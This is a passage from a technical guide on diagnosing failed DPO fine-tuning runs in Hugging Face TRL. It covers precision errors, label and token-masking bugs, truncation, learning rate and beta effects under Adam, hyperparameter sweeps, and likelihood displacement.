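Different number formats can also make the policy and reference models disagree. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to save memory by loading the reference model in 8-bit. If compression lowers the reference's log-probabilities by 0.01 per token, a pair with a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one would start with a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. If the longer response were the rejected one, the loss would be 0.798. These errors may largely cancel in the average loss, so it helps to check the rewards of individual pairs.

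A user comparing implementations in Weights & Biases' *TRL/Original DPO* found that the original DPO code, with 32-bit numbers and two full models, did considerably better than TRL with LoRA and bf16, a 16-bit format. Precision is only one possible cause, since the code and the use of LoRA also differed.

The two common 16-bit formats fail differently. The largest number in fp16 is 65,504, and a larger intermediate value becomes infinite and can then turn into NaN. The bf16 format covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but has only about two or three significant digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If code adds up a response's token log-probabilities in bf16, a total near −300 can change only in steps of 2, which makes rewards jump by 0.2 at a beta of 0.1. Summing in 32-bit fixes this.

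The loss can also become infinite in fp16 if the code calculates $\sigma(m)$ first and then takes the logarithm. At a margin of −20, $\sigma(m)$ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which fp16 rounds to zero. A built-in log-sigmoid function avoids this. A correct run is unlikely to reach such a margin early on, but a run with no reference model can start there.

A user in the forum thread *I am training gemma3-12b-it* reported frequent NaN losses in fp16 and suspected, but was not sure, that gradient scaling was missing. Gradient scaling temporarily multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't round to zero. Overflow seems a more natural explanation for the NaNs, because missing gradient scaling would tend to produce gradients of zero.

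TRL uses bf16 unless the user chooses fp16. It also leaves `logging_nan_inf_filter` on, which keeps infinite and NaN losses out of the logged average. The logged loss can therefore look normal after numerical failure, so `grad_norm` is a better warning.

### Swapped labels and miscounted tokens

A script can reverse the chosen and rejected columns, for example by sorting scores in the wrong direction. The starting loss is still 0.693, and the loss, margin and accuracy then improve as usual, because the code computes them from the same reversed labels. Only the model's behaviour gets worse. Reading a few pairs after all preprocessing is the fastest check.

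Counting prompt tokens in the loss sounds more serious than it is. The log-probability of a prompt followed by a response is the sum of the two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If the code counts prompt tokens in the log-probabilities, they add the same amount to both responses, so they cancel from the margin and the gradient, apart from rounding. They no longer cancel if the code averages over tokens, formats the two prompts differently or adds an SFT term to the loss. Even when training is correct, the prompt tokens distort the logged rewards. `rewards/chosen` could fall because the prompt became less likely, which would look like likelihood displacement.

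Averaging the log-probabilities over a response's tokens does more damage. For 100-token responses, it has nearly the same effect as dividing beta by 100. A loss of 0.1 requires a margin of 2.25. At a beta of 0.1, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities normally has to grow by 22.5 to reach that margin, but with averaging it has to grow by about 2,250. The gradient weight therefore stays near one half for much longer. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, so the smaller gradients don't lead to proportionally smaller updates, and the model keeps drifting while the loss barely falls.

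TRL's `sigmoid_norm` loss averages log-probabilities over tokens to correct for response length, so someone could select it and keep a beta meant for sums. The documentation describes `logps/chosen` as the "average log-probability assigned by the model to the tokens", which could mean a per-token average or an average of the summed log-probabilities across responses. The size of the number usually shows which it is. A value of −150 must be a sum over tokens, while −1.5 for a long response is almost certainly a per-token average.

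### Chat templates, end tokens and truncation

A chat template is the arrangement of special markers that mark where each turn begins and ends. If training and later use have different templates, DPO may change the model's behaviour only in the training format, so the metrics look perfect but the model behaves no differently in use. In *Zephyr tags in repsonse, after fin etuning*, a user describes another symptom in a model with 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, its replies began with a role marker, and it sometimes also wrote the next user turn. A template mismatch is the likely but unconfirmed cause, and this was not a DPO run.

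The cause of doubled start tokens is clearer and has been diagnosed. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr showed that applying a template as text can insert a start token, and tokenising that text with `add_special_tokens=True` then adds another. Old scripts are at particular risk because they often applied the template by hand. The TRL 0.12.0 release notes, *Major and breaking changes*, show such code commented out because the trainer now formats conversations itself.

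A wrong chat template leaves the starting loss at 0.693, because the policy and reference models receive the same malformed text. The check is to decode a processed example with its special tokens visible and compare it with the input the finished model will receive.

End tokens also need checking. vwxyzjn, in *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, found that some models never learned to stop because TRL's SFT trainer had not always added an end token to the training text. Inspecting the token IDs confirmed this. In *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, the dataset did contain end tokens. The user traced the problem to code that excludes padding from the loss, which also excludes the real end tokens if the same token is used for padding. Both cases concern SFT. A model with either fault will already ramble when DPO starts, so people may blame DPO unless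 they sample from the SFT model first.

TRL's DPO trainer uses the end token as padding when the tokenizer has no padding token. This is harmless if the code identifies padding by position, but not if it masks every copy of that token. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function for models that lack a chat template. It copies a template from another tokenizer and sets the same end token in the tokenizer and the model.

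In DPO, the worst case is when only the chosen or only the rejected responses have end tokens, which truncation can cause. By default, TRL limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens and cuts the end of anything longer. If this cuts the chosen responses but not the shorter rejected ones, only the rejected ones keep their end tokens. Training then lowers the probability of stopping, and the model may run on or loop. A few lines of code can count how many responses in each column still have an end token.

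Truncation can also remove the part where the responses differ. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, two responses that first differ after that point become identical. A prompt longer than the limit leaves no response tokens. TRL 0.7.10 shortened the prompt first and cut the responses only if the text was still too long, so upgrading TRL can change which tokens remain. The trainer may not give a warning. One test in Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer* checks that a response limit of one token leaves exactly one token in both the chosen and rejected responses.

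A truncation fault in TRL 0.16.0 could put NaN in the log without a numerical failure. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer traced it to the `keep_end` option, which kept the last 1,024 positions of a padded batch. For a very short answer, those positions could all be padding, and the average of the model's outputs over no tokens is NaN. But the log-probability is a sum, which is zero over no tokens in both models, so that response would contribute nothing to the margin. Hugging Face has since deprecated the option.

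### A T5 model that repeated its labels

One TRL user posted a collapse together with the training script, so several of these explanations can be tested. The user had trained T5, a model with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, to count how often "the" occurs in a sentence and answer with a letter, "a" for none, "b" for one, and so on. Fine-tuning worked. The user then ran DPO on the same sentences, with the correct letter as the chosen response and each wrong letter as a rejected one, and the model produced strings such as "a a a a a a". With more training, the output got worse and began to include words from the training sentences, as in "aaacat".

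The user could not find the cause. The pretrained `t5-small` model failed in the same way, so the user's own pretraining and tokenizer are probably not the only cause. The script correctly loads a second copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference. It doesn't turn on fp16, so overflow is unlikely.

The learning rate is the most likely cause. The script, adapted from a Llama 2 example, defines LoRA settings but never passes them to the trainer, so it would update all the weights, with a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. TRL's current default is 10⁻⁶, and its documentation suggests about 10⁻⁵ for adapters.

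The end token may also be a cause, because a model that gets the answer right but fails to stop produces repeated letters. The fine-tuned model did stop, so DPO must have changed this. If the trainer left out the end tokens, nothing in the DPO loss directly preserved stopping. If it included them, DPO lowered the probability of the end token after every rejected letter. Printing the token IDs would show which happened, and a rerun with a much lower learning rate would test the main explanation. The rerun would need an older version of TRL, since the current trainer doesn't support models like T5.

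### The tests in order

The first check is to decode one processed batch and read it, including the special tokens. The next is to set TRL's `logging_steps` to 1, because by default the first logged loss is an average over ten updates, which hides the starting value.

1. Compute the loss before the first update, along with the rewards of individual pairs. With the standard loss, it should be 0.693 and every reward should be close to zero. This rules out a missing reference model and one that differs from the policy. Other losses start elsewhere: IPO, an alternative that TRL also offers, starts at 25 with a beta of 0.1.

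2. Replace each rejected response with a copy of the chosen one. The margin should stay at zero and the gradient norm should be almost zero. Any other result means that the code treats the two columns differently, for example in masking or end tokens, or that dropout is active. Give the prompt separately in this test, because otherwise TRL has to work out where it ends from the text the two responses share. Don't judge by whether the weights move, since Adam can turn tiny rounding errors into updates of normal size. This test can't detect a wrong reference model, because its error is the same on both sides.

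3. Train on a single pair for about 50 steps. The loss should fall towards zero. This rules out frozen weights, fully masked responses and a reference that changes with the policy. A loss that hardly falls while the log-probabilities change a lot suggests averaging. The chosen response may become less likely even if the code is correct.

4. Exchange the chosen and rejected columns and repeat a short run with the same seed. At step zero the two gradients are exact opposites, so the first updates should move the pair's log-probability gap in opposite directions. If the original run makes the unwanted behaviour more common and the exchanged run makes it rarer, the labels were reversed. If both runs break the text in the same way, the damage probably doesn't depend on which response is preferred, and the learning rate becomes a stronger suspect.

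5. Set the learning rate to zero, run 20 steps, save the model and reload it. The loss should stay at 0.693, and the reloaded model should answer exactly as it did at the start when always choosing the most likely token. A loss that varies between batches points to dropout or a mismatch between the models. If the reloaded model produces broken text, the fault lies in saving, loading or generation, since training changed nothing.

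6. Restore the normal learning rate and generate answers to the same prompts before training and after 1, 5 and 20 steps. Broken text before training rules out DPO as the cause. Damage after one step suggests a numerical fault or far too large an update, especially since TRL has no warm-up by default and starts at the full learning rate. Damage that builds up over 20 steps is more consistent with a problem in the settings, the data or the loss.

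The identical-pair test also helps explain a puzzling loss curve. An identical pair has a loss of 0.693 throughout training, so if truncation makes 20 per cent of the pairs identical, the average loss can't fall below 0.139. Some researchers include such pairs on purpose. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model on a dataset that kept them, and describes them as noisy. With the standard loss they have no gradient, so they take up places in a batch without changing the model.

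| Fault | Starting loss | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No reference model | Usually not 0.693 | Starting loss |
| Base model used as reference after LoRA SFT | Often below 0.693 | Starting loss |
| SFT adapter never loaded | 0.693 | Answers before training |
| Policy and reference share weights | 0.693 | Single pair |
| Dropout in the policy only | Slightly above 0.693 | Identical pairs, zero learning rate |
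| Compressed reference model | Near 0.693 | Rewards of individual pairs |
| Reversed labels | 0.693 | Reading the batch, exchanged columns |
| Prompt tokens counted | 0.693 | Recomputing one response by hand |
| Averaged log-probabilities | 0.693 | Single pair |
| Wrong template or doubled start token | 0.693 | Reading the batch |
| End token missing from both sides | 0.693 | Reading the batch |
| Differences cut off by truncation | 0.693 | Reading the batch, counting identical pairs |
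| Overflow in fp16 | NaN, or 0.693 if it occurs later | `grad_norm` |

### What passes every test

Faults that affect a minority of the data can pass all six tests. If one label in ten is reversed, the original run still moves in the right direction and the exchanged run in the wrong one. Truncation may affect only the longest examples, which one batch might not include. Finding either fault requires counts over the whole dataset. A template mismatch can also pass if the test prompts use the training format but the finished application doesn't. LoRA dropout and coarse bf16 sums may pass too, but they seem less likely to cause a sudden collapse.

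A DPO run can fail even when the code is correct. In *DPO training make model even worse*, a user found that the loss fell while both chosen and rejected responses became less likely, the rejected ones much more so. The user had compared the code with the official version and found the same logic. Someone else then printed the rewards in the official example and saw similar degradation. A bug specific to the user's code is therefore unlikely, and the pattern matches likelihood displacement.

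The other possible cause is the run's settings. In *DPO performed on the provided code-lab leads to gibberish result*, Saurav tried to teach a small model to call itself "Deep Qwen" and asked whether TRL had changed the data format it expects. The course notebook trained a 135-million-parameter model on only 100 examples, so its poor results were not surprising. But Saurav also got gibberish from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 examples on a GPU. Another user then got DPO to work on that model with few changes to the notebook, and named the choice of hyperparameters as a key factor. This is evidence against a general fault in TRL, although nobody diagnosed Saurav's run. The same user also solved the task with SFT alone.

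## Learning rate, beta and amount of data

A learning rate that is too high can wreck a model within a few updates, even if the code is correct. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, also matters that early. Beta has little effect until the margins have grown, and repeated epochs or a narrow set of prompts usually do damage later still. This order follows from the DPO loss and the optimiser most people use with it, so the point at which a run fails gives some clue to the cause.

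### The first updates

Before training, every margin is zero and the weight on each pair is one half, so the DPO gradient is

$$g = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Beta changes the size of this gradient but not its direction. With plain gradient descent, a beta ten times higher would make the first step ten times larger. But most DPO runs use Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each weight in the model, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\bar g$, and another of its square, $\overline{g^2}$. It then changes the weight by

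$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first update each average contains a single gradient, so the change is $-\eta\, g/(|g|+\epsilon)$. That is almost exactly $\eta$ in one direction or the other. Multiplying $g$ by ten makes no difference, because the factor appears above and below the line.

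Nearly every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate in the first update, whatever beta is. The T5 script's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ moves these weights 500 times as far as TRL's current default of 10⁻⁶ would. Gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, doesn't prevent this, because Adam cancels the shrinking too. Clipping is more useful later, when one unusually large gradient could otherwise dominate Adam's running averages.

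Beta continues to cancel while the margins are small. If the chosen response has gained 1 nat (one unit of natural-log probability) on the rejected one, the weight on the pair is 0.475 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.378 at 0.5. A fivefold difference in beta has therefore changed the relative weight by only about a fifth.

Warm-up makes a large difference over the same period. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, warmed up over the first 10 per cent of runs with about 2,031 updates. If a weight's gradient kept the same direction, the first ten updates would move the weight by a total of about 0.3 times the peak learning rate, compared with about 10 times without warm-up. But warming up over 10 per cent of a very short run gives little protection, since in Zhang's 39-update follow-up it would have covered only four updates.

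A simple test of this argument is to run 20 updates at a beta of 0.05 and again at 0.5, with the same seed and learning rate. At first, `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` should change by nearly the same amounts in both runs, while the logged margins differ by a factor of ten. If the generated text breaks down in both runs, changing beta is unlikely to fix it.

### Adam's epsilon and extra loss terms

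The cancellation fails if epsilon is large compared with the gradients. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a gradient norm of 1 spread evenly over the weights is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per weight. The usual epsilon of 10⁻⁸ is negligible by comparison. An epsilon of 10⁻⁴ is about nine times larger than the gradient, so the first update falls to a tenth of the learning rate, and halving beta would nearly halve the update.

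Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both values with Llama-3.1-8B in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Their DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and a larger Adam epsilon reduced these collapses. They explain that a very small epsilon makes Adam take steps of roughly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero, so the model's weights change in response to noise. They warn that a larger epsilon slows convergence, which a higher learning rate can offset.

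This supports the claim that Adam hides the size of the gradient, but it is weaker evidence about the first updates. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how many runs diverged or when. Much of their work used online DPO, in which the model generates new pairs as it trains. Their explanation concerns gradients that have become small, which normally happens later in training. With Adam's usual settings, the average of squared gradients mostly reflects about the last 1,000 updates, so a 40-update run would finish before the effect became strong.

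Extra loss terms are the other exception. Some people add an SFT term to DPO to keep the chosen response likely, and beta then changes the balance between the two terms. If the SFT term has a coefficient of 1 and sums over tokens, then at a beta of 0.1 the initial push on the chosen response has a weight of 1.05 and the push against the rejected one has a weight of 0.05, so the run is mostly SFT. If the SFT term averages over 100 tokens instead, the weights are 0.06 and 0.05. Lowering beta to 0.01 then changes them to 0.015 and 0.005. Adam can't cancel this change because it alters the direction of the gradient.

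Published sweeps mostly compare finished models, so they can only test the argument indirectly. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) fits it fairly well. In LoRA runs on Ministral-8B, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ made training unstable, with spikes in the gradient norm on refusal pairs, while a beta of 0.01 let the model drift and forget some of its instruction-following. Feng and Yang's sweep on GPT-2, which found little sensitivity to either setting, can't separate the two effects.

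### What beta does later

The predicted preference $\sigma(m_\theta)$ reaches 99 per cent when the margin is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. At a beta of 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability must therefore rise by about 46 nats relative to the rejected one's. That is 0.46 nats per token if both responses have 100 tokens, and 9.2 if they have 5.

| Beta | Gap needed for 99% (nats) | Per token over 100 tokens | Per token over 5 tokens |
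|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 4.6 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 0.92 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 0.46 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A change of 0.46 nats multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 1.6, while a change of 9.2 nats multiplies them by nearly 10,000. The short response's log-probability also has less room to rise. If a five-token chosen response starts at −5, it can gain at most 5 nats before its probability reaches one, so at least 41 of the 46 nats have to come from making the rejected response less likely. A 100-token chosen response that starts at −100 could in principle gain all 46.

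Short answers therefore need a higher beta or a run that stops sooner. The same applies to long responses that are identical until the last few tokens, because the shared opening cancels out of the margin. Answer length may also have contributed to the T5 collapse, where each answer was a single letter.

Many DPO runs stop well before they reach 99 per cent. Zhang's follow-up ended with a margin of 0.377, a gap of less than 4 nats. A low beta makes the gradient weight fade more slowly as the gap grows, but it doesn't by itself push the model further in each update. At a gap of 46 nats, the weight is 0.01 if beta is 0.1, but 0.39 if beta is 0.01. How far the model then drifts depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

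*Antislop* tested an extreme case of short answers, using pairs built around a single final token to stop the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from using 1,000 banned words and phrases. At a beta of 1.0, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1 per cent but suppressed only 74.7 per cent of the banned items. Quality fell markedly at betas of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01. A different loss, designed for single-token pairs, suppressed 94.4 per cent on the same data with negligible loss of quality, so the data alone didn't force a choice between suppression and quality.

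### A pirate style that did not take

Low beta can also be the only thing that makes a behaviour appear. In one forum exchange, a participant described trying to use DPO to make a Qwen3 model talk like a pirate, with pirate answers as chosen and normal answers as rejected. The model mostly kept talking normally. Lowering beta worked better than training longer, raising the learning rate or modifying the DPO loss, but it didn't produce pirate speech consistently. It also damaged the model's answers to the kind of instructions used in training and, to a lesser extent, to maths questions. Some of the output was broken text.

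The model has 30 billion parameters, so this is not evidence about small models, even though only about 3 billion are active for each token. The participant used LoRA and didn't give the values of beta. Still, a simple calculation shows how both results could come from the same change. Suppose a pirate answer starts 200 nats less likely than a normal one. At a beta of 0.1, a gain of 46 nats is enough for a 99 per cent preference, but the pirate answer is still 154 nats behind, so the metrics look excellent while the model talks normally. At a beta of 0.01, the same preference requires a gain of 460 nats, which makes the pirate answer more likely than the normal one but is also a much larger change to the model.

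Another participant got a similar failure on the 30-billion-parameter model, then changed the prompts instead of beta. They added an instruction to play a fictional character, in both training and testing, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model talked like a pirate on about 60 per cent of new prompts. The instruction presumably made pirate speech more likely before training, so DPO had less to change. The larger model may also have helped. For a small model, running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO would serve the same purpose as the instruction.

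### What the sweeps found

Mahadik and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep, on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each run started from an SFT model and lasted one epoch on 258,622 pairs, in batches of 128. Learning rates mostly ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and beta from 0.01 to 0.08. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins), so the best would win about 84.5 per cent of comparisons against the worst. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point.

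The smaller models did best at higher learning rates. Averaged over eleven benchmarks, the best rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.6 billion parameters, 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7 billion, 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 4 billion, 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 8 billion and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14 billion. So small size alone is a poor reason to choose a very low rate. When students trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, the loss hardly moved from 0.69, possibly because the rates were too low. But they also saw gradient spikes, so a low rate didn't guarantee a smooth run.

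The best beta was 0.01 at every size, the lowest value in the grid. This seems to contradict *Antislop*, but the learning rates were low and full chat responses spread the change over many tokens. Other sweeps preferred higher values:

- On Ministral-8B, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports accuracies of 70.1, 71.8, 73.7 and 72.9 per cent at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Each is from one seed. A later model varied by about 0.6 points across three seeds, so the drop at 0.01 looks real, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 may not be.
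- *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that lower betas gave better results on average but more variable ones, and recommends 0.05. If the runs also differed in learning rate, this is what a weaker brake would produce.
- *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) also favours 0.05, for a Mistral model that writes nursing notes. But perplexity at the three betas it tried ranged only from 13.98 to 14.20, with a reported spread of about 2.9 around each value. This doesn't support a preference for any of them.

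In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, settings transferred badly between models and datasets. The best shared setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion one. When they switched the preference data to UltraFeedback, the best setting for the 8-billion-parameter model became the worst in the shared grid, and the new best one had a learning rate four times higher. They attribute this change to the data, but UltraFeedback is also smaller, so those runs had only about 469 updates, and a higher learning rate could partly compensate for having fewer updates.

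Validation loss was a poor guide to the right setting. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat performance. In a separate search on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the run with the lowest loss, at a learning rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, ranked 16th of 18 for chat. Accuracy on the training pairs was more useful for choosing a learning rate for the two smallest models, though not for the larger ones. Benchmark scores after about 30 per cent of training predicted the final ranking fairly well at every size, so short trial runs are worthwhile.

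These results show that a run can finish normally and still leave the model worse than before. They don't show how often a bad learning rate causes broken text, because the main grid covered a fairly narrow range and each setting had only one training seed.

### Learning rates with and without LoRA

LoRA runs generally use higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. In the table, "full" includes work that doesn't mention LoRA, because such work usually uses full fine-tuning. One row comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), which searched over a wide range of settings. The last row comes from a model card that FriendliAI hosts for a version of SmolLM-135M trained to answer questions about machine-learning papers.

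| Source | Model size | Method | Learning rate | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, follow-up | 8 billion | Full | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | 8 billion | Full | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 or 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.9 billion | Full | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, best settings | 4 and 8 billion | Full | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, best settings | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Full | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
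| Feng and Yang | 124 million | Full | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 |
| *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, range searched | GPT-2 and 2.8 billion | Full | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 10 |
| TRL's suggestion for adapters | Any | LoRA | About 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Not specified |
| *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, best setting | 8 billion | LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
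| FriendliAI's SmolLM card | 135 million | LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |

One possible reason for the difference in these examples is how LoRA is initialised. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so $A$ receives no gradient at first, and the first Adam update changes only $B$, moving each entry by about the learning rate. With LoRA's scaling factor set to 1, the full weight matrix changes by $B$ times $A$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common initialisation gives the entries of $A$ a standard deviation of about 0.009, so at rank 32 each full weight changes by about 0.05 times the learning rate. On that first update, a LoRA rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ therefore moves individual weights about as far as full fine-tuning at a rate of 10⁻⁶.

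This matches the table surprisingly well for 8-billion-parameter models, but it applies only to the first update. After that, both LoRA matrices change, and their product can grow faster. LoRA also confines the change to a few directions, so the same movement per weight can have a different effect on the text. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, the model learned too slowly within three epochs at a LoRA rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and was somewhat unstable at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the safe range may be fairly narrow.

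The SmolLM run shows that small models do not always collapse at high learning rates. It used a rank of 32 and ran for 2,757 updates over three epochs. Accuracy on held-out pairs reached 72 per cent. The model's responses scored almost the same as the SFT model's on three measures of variety, where a model stuck repeating one phrase should have scored lower.

It is a weak counterexample, because the results are self-reported, come from one run and include no direct measure of text quality. Varied nonsense could pass the variety tests. Many pairs must still have had small or negative margins, even though the average of 1.65 looks healthy, because the held-out loss of 0.457 is much higher than the 0.176 a single pair with that margin would have. The run also used roughly 118,000 pairs, so it is weak evidence about training at 2 × 10⁻⁴ on a few hundred.

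### Few prompts and repeated epochs

A small dataset can make updates more consistent with each other, which moves the weights further. If a weight's gradient has the same sign in every batch, 100 Adam updates move it by about 100 times the learning rate. If the signs are random, the movements largely cancel and the total is closer to 10 times the learning rate. Real training falls between these extremes, but training on pairs that all teach the same refusal will be nearer the first. The model can then move a long way towards refusing everything before the loss shows any sign of it.

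Batch size also matters because it sets the number of updates per epoch. With 800 pairs, one epoch is about 6 updates in batches of 128 but 400 in batches of 2. Adam doesn't make each update smaller just because the batch is smaller, so using the learning rate from a company's recipe with tiny batches on one graphics card may move the model much further per epoch. It helps to compare runs by updates as well as epochs.

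Repeating the data can make a model worse even when the first pass works. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using LoRA and a beta of 0.01. After one epoch, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 45.0 per cent after two epochs and 34.7 per cent after four. With two modified losses, the win rate stayed above 48 per cent throughout, so repetition alone doesn't explain the fall. The low beta may have contributed, but Pipano and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with a higher beta.

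*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* offers weaker evidence that extra epochs do damage. Most of its GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B runs reached their lowest validation loss after the first of five epochs, but validation loss predicted quality poorly in the Qwen3 sweep. In the Ministral-8B experiments, however, accuracy was higher with the default three epochs (73.7 per cent) than with one (69.8 per cent). One epoch is a sensible starting point, but whether to continue should depend on the quality of sampled answers.

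### Starting DPO without SFT

DPO doesn't always fail without SFT first, as Pant's 350-million-parameter model showed. In the student project on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version trained with DPO alone gave the chosen response the higher probability in 46.9 per cent of test pairs, compared with 51.1 per cent for the version trained with SFT and then DPO. The original model scored 52.6 per cent, so neither version improved on it by this measure.

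*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, though in a much larger model. It tested whether OLMo-3.1-32B could report when researchers had inserted a concept into its internal activations. After one epoch of DPO with LoRA on 5,000 pairs, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points when training started from the SFT model and by 8.4 points when it started from the base model. This shows that DPO can work without SFT, but the model is large and the ability unusual, so it doesn't show that a small model will keep writing well.

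A bad SFT stage can be worse than skipping SFT. Mahadik and colleagues tried five SFT learning rates, and the highest, 5 × 10⁻⁴, consistently gave worse models before DPO began.

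## What the loss function permits even when everything is set up correctly

Likelihood displacement can happen even with correct code and sensible settings. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so nothing in it stops the chosen response's probability from falling. That doesn't explain why the probability falls, since every DPO step includes a term that works to raise it.

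### A lower loss with a less likely chosen response

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one and a third that isn't in the dataset. Beta is 0.1. The table shows each response's probability under the reference model and under two policies that training might reach.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Other | DPO loss | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 1.20 |
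| Chosen response falls | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.7999 | 0.384 | 1.61 |
| Chosen response doubles | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.350 | 0.51 |

When the chosen response's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the rejected response's falls from 0.3 to 0.0001, their log-probabilities change by −0.41 and −8.01. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 7.60 = 0.76, so the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.384. The SFT loss rises from 1.20 to 1.61 because it depends only on the chosen response's probability. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 would lower the DPO loss by only another 0.034.

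*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar example to its limit. If the rejected response has exactly zero probability, the DPO loss is zero even if the chosen response has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen response has a probability of one. Real models don't reach this limit, since at a beta of 0.1 even a DPO loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 nats.

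Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, multiplying its probabilities for all the dataset's responses to a prompt by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The remaining probability can go to unseen responses in any proportions. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination.

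In the pharmacist example, the loss would be the same whether the other response was a referral in different words, a dose or broken text. Yin and colleagues argue that the shift can even help when the chosen response isn't the best one available. If the task is to write fast code, for example, the model may already favour a faster program than the chosen one. There is less to gain when the chosen response already follows the rule.

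### The gradient-ratio argument

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, tried to explain why DPO seems better at suppressing bad responses than at promoting good ones. (This is a different group from Feng and Yang.) They write $x_1$ for the chosen response's probability divided by its reference value, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss for one pair is then $-\log\big(x_1^\beta/(x_1^\beta+x_2^\beta)\big)$, and its slopes in the two directions have the ratio

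$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

Once the chosen response's probability has fallen to 0.2 and the rejected one's to 0.0001, a tiny change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss 2,000 times as much as an equal change in the chosen one's.

But this argument can't explain why the probability of the chosen response falls. Feng and colleagues assume that training raises $x_1$ above 1 and lowers $x_2$ below 1, so they can predict at most a slow rise. They also ran no experiments.

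Another difficulty is that training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. A language model produces a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. When a probability is tiny, changing its logit barely changes the probability, which cancels the steep slope.

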